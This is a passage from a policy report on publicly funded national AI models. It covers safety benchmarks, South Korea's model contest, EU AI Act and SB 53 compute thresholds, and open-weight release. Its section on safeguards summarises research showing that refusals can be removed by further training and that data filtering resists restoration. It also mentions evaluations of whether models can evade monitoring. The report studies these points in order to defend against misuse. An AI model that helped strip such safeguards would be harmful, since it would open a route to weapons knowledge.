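Local safety standards can include restrictions that others would call censorship. SEA-SafeguardBench's annotators had to consider whether a text was culturally appropriate under a country's traditions and regulations. They disagreed about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. Thai law punishes insults to the monarchy but doesn't ban all criticism.

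The team reasonably labelled such cases "sensitive", but counted sensitive answers as harmful when scoring the filters. A filter could therefore score higher by blocking lawful criticism of the monarchy. The team also reported scores without the sensitive cases, so users of the benchmark can separate sensitive answers from harmful ones.

Vague safety requirements are riskier when the state funds the model, because a government could require the model to respect "local norms" and use the phrase to suppress criticism of itself. A safety mandate that named particular harms, such as fraud, incitement to violence or help with weapons, would make this harder.

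South Korean developers make a similar argument about norms. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Upstage, reports that in blind comparisons of Korean conversations, the company's model had its widest leads on alignment, honesty and safety. Its explanation is that a model can speak fluent Korean and still apply foreign ideas about which requests are harmful. This is plausible, but a developer's comparison of conversational style and judgment cannot replace tests of dangerous abilities.

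### South Korea's elimination rounds

South Korea has the strongest means of enforcing a safety duty, because it regularly decides which teams keep their public support. It launched its programme in June 2025, aiming to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The models are large, with 519 billion weights in SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, and 102 billion in Upstage's, Solar Open.

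In August 2026 the science ministry cut the number of teams from four to three: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Each winner gets GPUs that would cost about 40 billion won to rent for six months.

The scoring for that round appears in 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, a report for the news site iNews24:

| Part of the evaluation | Points | Average | Gap between first and fourth |
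|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Expert review | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User review | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

None of these parts is for safety. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from an index of general ability by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 15 from tests by a Korean public agency, the National Information Society Agency. Those tests or the expert review could have included safety questions, but the ministry hasn't announced any points for them.

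Motif Technologies, the eliminated team, couldn't get a clear account of the scoring at the time either. It had the best score on the Artificial Analysis index, 47 against 37 for the next team, but came last overall. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the company asked the ministry to disclose the detailed scores and criteria. A vice-minister had already declined to give a breakdown, saying it might harm the company.

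The gaps were narrow enough that a safety test worth five or ten points might have changed the result, which would have given every team a reason to prepare for it. Under the published scoring, a team that uses a month of GPU time on safety may fall behind on the benchmarks. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) reflects similar priorities. The seven categories in its main evaluation of the model include mathematics, code and Korean but not safety, though the company may have tested safety separately.

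The ministry can still change this, because in August it had not settled the method for the third round and planned to consult the three remaining teams. It expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). A separate programme to build a frontier model is expected to start in March with 4.7 trillion won, and safety conditions would matter more there because the models should be more capable.

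The ministry would do better to exclude any model that fails a minimum safety test, whatever its total score, than to award points for safety. If safety were worth ten points out of 100, a team could make up for a model that readily gives bomb-making instructions by doing well in mathematics.

### The four questions applied to the five programmes

The table covers duties specific to each programme and leaves out general law.

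| Programme | Whom does it bind on safety? | What must that party do? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | Nobody, as far as is known | No known safety duty beyond complying with the law | Nobody named for safety | Nothing stated |
| GPT-NL | Nobody, as far as is known; the team has a duty about data | Seek data suitable for commercial use | Nobody named for safety | Nothing stated |
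| SEA-LION | Nobody, as far as is known | Nothing; the team chose to build tests and filters | The team, and anyone who reruns its public benchmark | Nothing stated |
| LLM-jp | Nobody, as far as is known; its funding has a general aim of transparency and reliability | Nothing specific; the team chose to build and use its dataset | The team; a shared national benchmark is due in 2027 | Nothing stated |
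| South Korea | The competing teams, but only to the contest's rules | Score well overall; safety has no stated weight | The ministry, a testing company, a public agency, experts and users | A low total score ends public support; no separate penalty for an unsafe model |

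## Laws that bind public developers without any special mandate

Most national programmes have no safety duty of their own, but their developers must still obey the AI laws that apply to everyone. The two that matter most here are the EU's AI Act of 2024 and the part of California's SB 53 that regulates developers. Both apply their strictest duties only to models trained with a very large amount of computing, and Apertus falls below both thresholds.

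### When the AI Act covers a public model

The AI Act's model duties fall on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The definition expressly includes public authorities and agencies, and it applies whether or not users pay. Providers outside the EU have the same duties, so a Swiss model comes under the Act once people in Germany can download it. When several institutions build a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which could affect a large consortium such as OpenEuroLLM.

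The Act exempts models that developers make and use for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A university that trains a model to study how refusals fail, and keeps it on its own machines, therefore has no duties under the Act. The exemption depends on the model's purpose, not on who built it. Apertus would not qualify, because anyone can download it and Swisscom sells access to it.

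The Act's duties apply to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A specialised biology model would usually fall outside this definition.

### What the Act requires

| Type of model | Provider's main duties |
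|---|---|
| General-purpose | Keep technical documentation for regulators; inform firms that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| General-purpose and open, without systemic risk | Have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| Systemic-risk, whether open or closed | All the duties for general-purpose models, and also: test the model, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model and its hardware from intruders |

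To get the relief for open models, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. A licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. A provider of open models based outside the EU also doesn't need to appoint a representative there.

Only the Act's systemic-risk duties deal directly with dangerous abilities. The provider of an ordinary open model has to explain where the model's training data came from, but doesn't have to check whether the model can help someone produce a nerve agent. Most publicly funded models in Europe are open and fairly small, so the lightest requirements apply to them.

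A systemic-risk model is one whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training starts. The provider can try to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of users. A public model below the threshold could therefore come under the strictest duties, but only if the Commission had a reason to examine it.

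The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only systemic-risk models. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a risk framework, examines at least four dangers (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and reports to the Commission's AI Office before release. Signing is voluntary and gives providers a recognised way to demonstrate compliance. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate it by other means. As under SB 53, the developer sets its own levels of acceptable risk, though the AI Office can challenge them.

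### Enforcement since August 2026

The model duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Apertus was released a month too late to qualify for that extension.

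*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists the maximum fine under the EU AI Act as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Act applies whichever is higher. For a public laboratory with an income of €60 million, 3% would be €1.8 million, so the maximum would be €15 million, a quarter of its income. That is a serious threat, though the government that funds the laboratory might end up paying the fine.

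The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It is not known to have questioned any public developer. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It will probably look first at the companies with the strongest models.

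In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including figures on compute. Public projects might be easier to check than companies, because a national computing centre keeps its own records of who used how many chips.

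The Act's main amendment so far is the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2026. It postpones the rules for high-risk uses, such as marking exams or screening job applicants, to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the Omnibus simplifies the duties of smaller organisations. None of these changes removes the systemic-risk duties. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

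The delay affects public bodies that use AI, even if they never train a model. From December 2027, many of them will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy a high-risk system. A school authority that used Apertus to grade exams would have to consider whether the grading treated some pupils unfairly. Because the assessment is about rights, it wouldn't show whether Apertus could help with a cyberattack.

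### Who counts as a developer in California

SB 53 applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the EU's, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. Every such developer must publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, report critical safety incidents, and protect certain employees who raise concerns.

Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a risk plan, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of any risks from using models internally. This last duty could be important for a public laboratory that used a powerful model only internally, because the EU's model duties generally start when a provider puts a model on the market.

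The civil penalty applies only to large developers. If a research institute with a budget of $200 million trained a frontier model and hid an accident, it would break the law, but the Attorney General couldn't seek that penalty.

SB 53 doesn't define "person", so it is unclear whether the University of California or a state agency counts as one. A private university almost certainly does. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" under the state's False Claims Act. It relied partly on a rule that general words in a statute don't cover government bodies if that would interfere with their sovereign powers. The findings in SB 53 also refer to companies and industry, which suggests legislators weren't thinking about public developers.

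SB 53 may still cover public developers. Publishing a safety plan would hardly stop a university from doing its public work, and the act requires courts to interpret it liberally. SB 1047, its vetoed predecessor, limited "person" to non-governmental bodies, and SB 53 doesn't repeat that limit. A court could reasonably decide either way. If the University of California were covered, its income, in the tens of billions of dollars, would easily pass the revenue test. A state department funded by taxes is harder to classify because a budget allocation may not count as "revenue".

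SB 53 probably wouldn't apply to a federal public option. States generally can't regulate federal agencies unless Congress agrees, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The act also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Congress would need to set safety duties for the Centers for AI Services, the agency that Sanders and colleagues propose.

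Neither law imposes duties for AI models on the owner of a computer merely for renting it out. CalCompute would have no such duties under SB 53, and a gigafactory operator's duties would depend mainly on its contract.

New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may tighten its own law. In November 2026, its governor announced next steps on mandatory safety standards.

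### How much computing the thresholds represent

Developers can estimate the operations in a training run from two numbers, the model's weights ($N$) and the tokens it reads ($D$):

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. Apertus has 70 billion weights and read 15 trillion tokens:

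$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

The larger Apertus model's training compute was 63% of the EU's threshold and about 6% of California's. If the team had trained the same model on 24 trillion tokens, or a model with 112 billion weights on the same data, Apertus would have passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and been presumed to pose systemic risk. The smaller version, with 8 billion weights, took about 7 × 10^23 operations, which is still enough to count as general-purpose under the Commission's rule of thumb.

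A model's size can overstate the computation needed to train it. Some large models activate only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the formula should count only those. A model with 500 billion weights that used 30 billion at a time and was trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a third as many as Apertus.

The formula leaves out post-training, which both laws count. The EU also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. A model just under a threshold after pretraining can therefore cross it later.

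The other way to estimate compute is from the hardware. If a large run achieves 40% of an H100's 10^15 operations per second, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second.

| H100-equivalents | Comparable facility | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | A large public research computer | 58 days | 19 months |
| 25,000 | Smallest medium gigafactory, phase 1 | 12 days | 116 days |
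| 40,000 | Smallest large gigafactory, phase 1 | 7 days | 72 days |
| 100,000 | Smallest large gigafactory, phase 2 | 3 days | 29 days |

A team could reach the EU's threshold on a research computer only if it had the whole machine for two months, and public computers usually have many teams waiting. Even Britain's largest award would fall well short. But a customer at any of the planned gigafactories could cross the threshold within two weeks.

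The imaginary company in Lyon that books 30,000 chips for three months would use about 9.3 × 10^25 operations, far above the EU's threshold and just below California's. If its engineers got 43% of the chips' peak performance instead of 40%, it would cross California's threshold too. An outsider who knew only the booking couldn't tell whether the model had crossed California's threshold.

### Why a capable model can fall below the line

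Legislators use compute because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet test the model. But compute is a proxy for ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). Those models would therefore not count as frontier models under California's definition.

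The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there noted that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. If even one did, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer with a duty to publish a risk plan. But the plan and the risk summaries it must publish at release have to cover only its frontier models. The whistleblower rules also protect employees who report serious dangers from its smaller general models.

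Post-training explains part of the gap. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and its GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining. Both laws count the operations used in post-training, but that count can't show how well a developer used them.

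Public models also benefit from better methods, especially once those methods are published. The LessWrong commenter guessed that techniques new in 2026 make training about three times as efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2026 would need about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2029, less than Apertus used. A national laboratory could then match the capability of a strong commercial model of 2026 without reaching either threshold.

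California's Legislature expected its definition to become outdated, so the Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department took public comments until June 2026, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered. The Legislature would still have to pass any change. The EU process is faster because the Commission can adjust the threshold itself by delegated act.

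Lowering a threshold brings in more developers. EconoTimes reports in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs in November 2026, saying it would burden smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. He put leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times the cutoff. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below 10^26 and may have been below the cutoff. The worry about cost is still reasonable for public projects, many of which have small teams and no compliance department.

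Anthropic would rather combine tests of a finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building new AI. This would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold missed. But a developer would learn the result only after training, and a company that runs its own tests has some control over how thorough they are. The EU's arrangement, a compute threshold plus the power to designate models below it, seems the better basis for a law, provided the AI Office has enough staff to find those models.

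### Is general law enough?

The European Commission's *AI Act* page presents the Act, the AI Factories and two related programmes as a package that will "guarantee safety". This approach suggests that a public computer doesn't need detailed safety rules of its own, because the Act deals with dangerous models wherever developers train them.

There are good reasons to hold public developers to general law alone. A dangerous model is equally dangerous whether a ministry or a company made it, so the same tests should apply to both. General law also supplies an outside authority with the power to punish, which most public AI programmes lack. For systemic-risk models, the EU AI Act names the provider, lists its duties, puts the AI Office in charge of checking and provides for fines, so it meets all four conditions for a safety mandate. Extra rules for public developers could slow them down relative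 to private competitors. And if a public model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, testing it for catastrophic abilities may waste money that the team could spend on more ordinary faults.

SB 53's findings support exempting weaker models for now. The California Legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But it found that models from those companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

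Relying on general law leaves out most of the public AI described so far. Apertus is below both thresholds. SEA-LION and LLM-jp come under the AI Act only if their developers offer them in the EU. Research computers such as NAIRR's mostly host projects that are exempt, specialised or too small, and the computers' owners have no duties regarding the models. California's law may not apply to public developers at all.

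General law also depends on companies' own knowledge. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as relying on frontier companies to design their own risk practices and on government bodies to check their claims. Those checks would be weaker where a government regulates its own model. This is less of a problem for national models in the EU, because the AI Office doesn't answer to the Dutch or Spanish government, but it would be more of a problem for a Commission-funded model such as OpenEuroLLM's.

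Public funders may want more from a model than the law requires of a company. Switzerland could reasonably ask for safety tests in its national languages, and Japan for tests on local kinds of fraud, although no general law requires either.

Apart from such local tests, a special mandate therefore adds little for a public model trained with more than 10^25 operations and available in the EU. For smaller public models, and for every public computer, a duty to look for dangerous abilities could usually come only from the funder's own conditions. A proportionate condition might start with a short screening test and require the full systemic-risk assessment only if the model did worryingly well.

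## Open release and what it does to safety commitments

The EU's AI Act imposes fewer requirements on open models than on closed ones, and most publicly funded models are open, or will be if their developers keep their promises. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* commits the consortium to publishing its data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics. Publication lets outsiders look for faults in a model, but it also removes most of the developer's power to address them.

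### What outsiders gain and the developer loses

Anyone with the weights can repeat a test on exactly the same model. Two laboratories that measure different jailbreak rates for a commercial chatbot may have tested different versions, because the company can change the model between tests. If their results differ for Apertus 70B, they can check that they have the same files and then look for the mistake in their methods.

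Published training data also helps researchers trace where a model's answers come from. If a model correctly explains how a toxin works, a researcher can search the data to see whether the explanation appears there or the model pieced it together. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) points out that some leading developers say they filter harmful text, but none gives precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Apertus's developers did describe their filters, so outsiders can tell that none of the filters targets weapons knowledge.

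Releasing a model's weights limits what its developer can do about dangers discovered later. A national laboratory might publish a model in January and learn in March that it gives accurate advice on making a toxin. If the laboratory ran the model only as a service, it could block those answers the same day and check its logs to see who had asked. With the weights public, it could issue a corrected version and ask everyone to switch, but anyone who wanted the toxin advice would keep the old copy even if careful users switched. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, which found "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

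A duty to monitor use or withdraw a faulty model has little effect once the weights are released. The public's protection then depends on what safeguards the developer built in before release and how well they survive when other people retrain the model.

### How long safeguards last

Trained refusals survive badly. Post-training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place and adds a thin layer of behaviour on top, which more training can remove. According to O'Brien and colleagues, people can consistently undo existing safeguards, including ones designed to resist tampering, within several hundred steps of further training. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights.)

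Further training can also weaken safeguards by accident. In the team's tests, circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics, quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary text unrelated to biology. This is a problem for public models because their developers often present them as foundations for others to adapt. For example, a canton that trained one on its own tax guidance could unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards.

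The effect of removing dangerous material before training seems to last longer. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on unfiltered data and others on data without texts on dangerous biology.

The team used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 biology documents. A program then flagged any training text that contained at least two of them. The stricter version of the filter deleted every flagged text, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, the milder version kept flagged texts that a small classifier labeled harmless, so it deleted only 5.0% of the documents. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing used in training.

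To measure the effect of filtering, the team asked about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their knowledge of other subjects.

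The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on the relevant biology. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood.

A filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied with the question, for example from a web search. Adding circuit breaking largely fixed this, but none of the defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The team also tried teaching models false biology, which did little good and sometimes raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

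The experiment is also small. By the formula used earlier, training each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, and training the larger Apertus took about 280 times as many. A bigger model might infer the missing facts from the general biology left in its training data. The hostile training took about 17 hours on two chips, so the results don't guarantee protection against a state or a well-funded group.

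Filtering training data works much better against some dangers than others. It suits biological weapons because help with building one depends on specialised facts that most users will never need. It is less useful against scam emails, which take no special knowledge to write, and against cyberattacks, because a model that can repair a security flaw already has most of the skills required to exploit one.

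Filtering seems to require little extra computing from a public laboratory. The team's filtering run took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or about 2,900 GPU hours. At the same rate, filtering Apertus's 15 trillion tokens would take about 80,000 GPU hours, less than 1% of the total used for Apertus and its related models. Making filters for hundreds of languages would be harder, because dangerous text may exist in Russian or Chinese, where an English word list would miss it.

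### Does a weaker public model add any danger?

One argument for open release, which holds even if every safeguard fails, is that publishing a weaker model gives criminals nothing new if they can already download a stronger one. Apertus 70B scored far below Meta's Llama 3.3 on general knowledge, so anyone who wanted help with a crime would have had little reason to choose it.

The strength of this argument depends on what people can already download, and that is now a great deal.

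| Source and date | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail closed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Benchmark scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
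| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Benchmark scores, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

Epoch AI, which published *Open-weight models*, keeps a running series of comparisons between open and closed models. It finds that open models generally trail closed ones by four months, which is about the gap it finds between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it.

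The gap between open and closed models narrows and widens quickly. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Six weeks later, Kimi was three months behind. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on LessWrong, found a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with secret questions.

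How much danger a public model adds depends on how it compares with the best open model, since that is what a criminal would otherwise use. Epoch AI found in October that Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users, and turn them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A public model that can't do this adds very little danger, but one that could do it for $50, or could attack software that defeats GLM-5.3, would add some.

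This argument fails when a public model becomes the best downloadable model for a dangerous task, even if its overall score is mediocre. A biology model trained on a public research computer could reach that point without being able to hold a conversation. National language models could reach it for fraud, because governments fund them to write better Burmese or Romansh than foreign models do, and fluent Burmese would help scammers defraud Burmese pensioners. The harm from such fraud would be new, though much smaller than that of a pandemic.

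Another weakness of the argument that a release adds little risk when a better model is already available is that every developer can use it. If ten laboratories each publish a model slightly weaker than the best one available, none adds much risk, but the least careful of their competitors has set the level of capability that they all treat as acceptable to release. That level can't be lowered later, because nobody can recall the models that set it.

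A public project could test, at fairly low cost, whether its model gives more help with weapons and cyberattacks than models people can already download. It would remove refusals from its own model and the strongest downloadable ones, then run the same tests on all of them. If its model did better than the rest on any test, the project would need some justification for publishing the weights other than that similar models are already available.

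### Free computing for open frontier models

The EU has written open release into the law on its gigafactories. Under Article 12b(11) of the January 2026 regulation, the Joint Undertaking can give the EU's access time for free to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". It must choose the projects through an EU-wide competition. The one duty the Council of the European Union attached to the finished models is that they "shall be made widely available" to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe.

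The clause contains no safety condition, so a project needn't test its model or show anyone the results before publishing. The regulation's new definitions don't cover "open-frontier", so it is unclear whether a project must publish the weights or could satisfy the clause with a widely accessible service. The Joint Undertaking's Governing Board sets the conditions for the EU's access time and can make specific rules for strategic and security-related projects. It could therefore require tests without going back to the Council.

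A contest along these lines began on Europe's existing supercomputers four weeks after the Council adopted the regulation. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in words close to the clause's but did not cite it. The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. According to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), the model had to have at least 400 billion weights, comply fully with the AI Act and follow open science principles, including open weights. Digital SME's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* adds a commitment to European values. None of these announcements mentions a safety test beyond whatever the AI Act requires.

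In June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The Commission promises an openly available model in all 24 official EU languages in its announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), which does not mention safety. Domyn already builds models for banks, defence and manufacturing, according to Heise's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. The EUROPA model should have about 500 billion weights and appear in 2027, according to 葉 (2026) in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, a Taiwanese news item.

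The AI Act condition may impose real obligations here. If EUROPA's chips run at 40% of peak performance, reaching the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 800 H100-equivalents running for a year. The prize would supply that many if EuroHPC's machines totalled about 32,000 H100-equivalents. JUPITER alone has about 24,000, and EuroHPC had bought 12 supercomputers by February (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The full award would therefore probably take the model past the threshold, and Domyn would then have to assess systemic risks and report to the AI Office even if it released the weights openly.

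The announcements include no plan for bad results. If a consortium found a dangerous ability in its finished model, the law would require it to reduce the risk, while the contest rules would require it to publish the weights. The law should prevail, but the developers would have to argue this to a sponsor that had promised Europe an open model. The contest also undermines the argument that public models are too weak for open release to pose much risk, because the Commission wants a model that outperforms the state of the art. If EUROPA succeeds, it will be one of the strongest models anyone can download. Given the amount of computing available, it will more likely trail the leading models, but its sponsors can hardly plan on that.

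An earlier EU contest, the Large AI Grand Challenge, gave its winners more flexibility. They had to train a model of at least 30 billion parameters and then either release it under a non-commercial open-source licence or publish their research findings, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*. A team whose model raised safety concerns could have published its findings and withheld the weights. The EU probably offered this choice more to suit the winners' commercial interests than for safety, but a rule for frontier models could copy it.

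A Horizon research call for 2027, described in CORDIS's *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, funds the training of a frontier model and research on efficiency and safety. Suggested topics include hidden misbehaviour, jailbreaks and interpretability. This research could produce better safety tests, but the call's description doesn't make release depend on passing them.

### Choices between open and closed

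A public laboratory doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Choice | What the developer keeps | Use by public projects |
|---|---|---|
| Service first, weights later | Monitoring and correction until the weights come out | None known |
| Service only | Monitoring, correction and withdrawal | None known among the main national models |
| Weights for users who accept terms | A way to warn users of faults | Apertus 1.5 |
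| Training data without weights | Control of the model | GPT-NL published the open part of its data in April 2026, separately from any model |
| Research findings without the model | Control of the model | An option in the Large AI Grand Challenge |

Staged release already happens in the private sector, for commercial reasons. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 as a service on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights ten days later (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). It promised the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after launch. Ten days is enough to spot a popular jailbreak but hardly enough to investigate a biological risk. A public laboratory under less commercial pressure could wait three months and state in advance which findings would stop publication. Without such criteria, the wait would only postpone release, because the laboratory would want to keep to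 the date it had announced.

Keeping the model permanently behind a service gives the developer the most control, but a service doesn't meet every user's needs. A hospital that can't send patient records outside its own network needs the weights, and so does a researcher who wants to study the model's internals. The laboratory could give some of these users access to the weights under contract. It could also filter the training data and offer the resulting model as a service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the operator of a closed model without dangerous knowledge could connect it to a restricted database for trusted users only, so that a virologist gets full answers but an anonymous visitor doesn't. Anyone could build the same database for an open model. Apertus is available through Public AI's chat, but its weights are also public.

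Publishing data without weights preserves much of the outside scrutiny that a full release would allow. Copyright holders can look for their work, and researchers can study bias or check what a filter missed. Someone who wanted to misuse the data would first have to pay for a training run. A laboratory should withhold only the material its filter removed, which would amount to a sorted reading list on dangerous subjects. Outsiders could still judge the filter if the laboratory published its error rates and let a few vetted experts examine a sample of the deleted material.

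## Proposals for public laboratories whose purpose is safety

Governments mostly fund public AI to widen access or to depend less on foreign companies. Four proposals from 2023 to 2026 would have them fund laboratories that could be more careful than competing companies. The proposals differ most on whether private companies could keep training the most powerful models.

### Laboratories beside private companies

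Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, made the earliest proposal in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He called for a network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Their only mission would be to defend humanity against "rogue AIs", systems that try to carry out harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. To do this, the laboratories would build their own advanced AI. Bengio argued that people facing an enemy smarter than themselves need help that is also smarter than they are.

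Governments would pay for most of the work but wouldn't control the laboratories, since a government might use the results against other countries or its political opponents. An umbrella organisation of member countries would set safety standards and might pool computing power. The rules would prohibit the laboratories from using AI for military or economic dominance. Researchers would share results within the network, but they wouldn't tell anyone outside it about their defensive methods or any discovery that made AI more capable.

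Bengio gives no budget and doesn't say which tests a laboratory must run before it builds a stronger system. Private companies would continue to operate, under regulation he recommends separately.

"CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, is a much more detailed plan from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes an institution for "trustworthy general-purpose AI", which mostly means systems that are reliable, safe and understandable. It would also build applications in fields such as cybersecurity and power grid management. The founding members would be EU and neighbouring countries, along with the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Their political representatives would form the governing board, and companies could only advise. The plan would cost €30–35 billion over three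 years, according to the earlier *CERN for AI* report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, including about €25 billion for data centres.

The blueprint's several safety duties include spending at least 25% of the computing and staff budget on foundational research, because money might otherwise go to projects with quick results. This reserve is larger and clearer than any in NAIRR's history. But the category includes making models reason more reliably and invent fewer facts. Companies already do this for commercial reasons, so the institution could meet the quota without much work on catastrophic risk.

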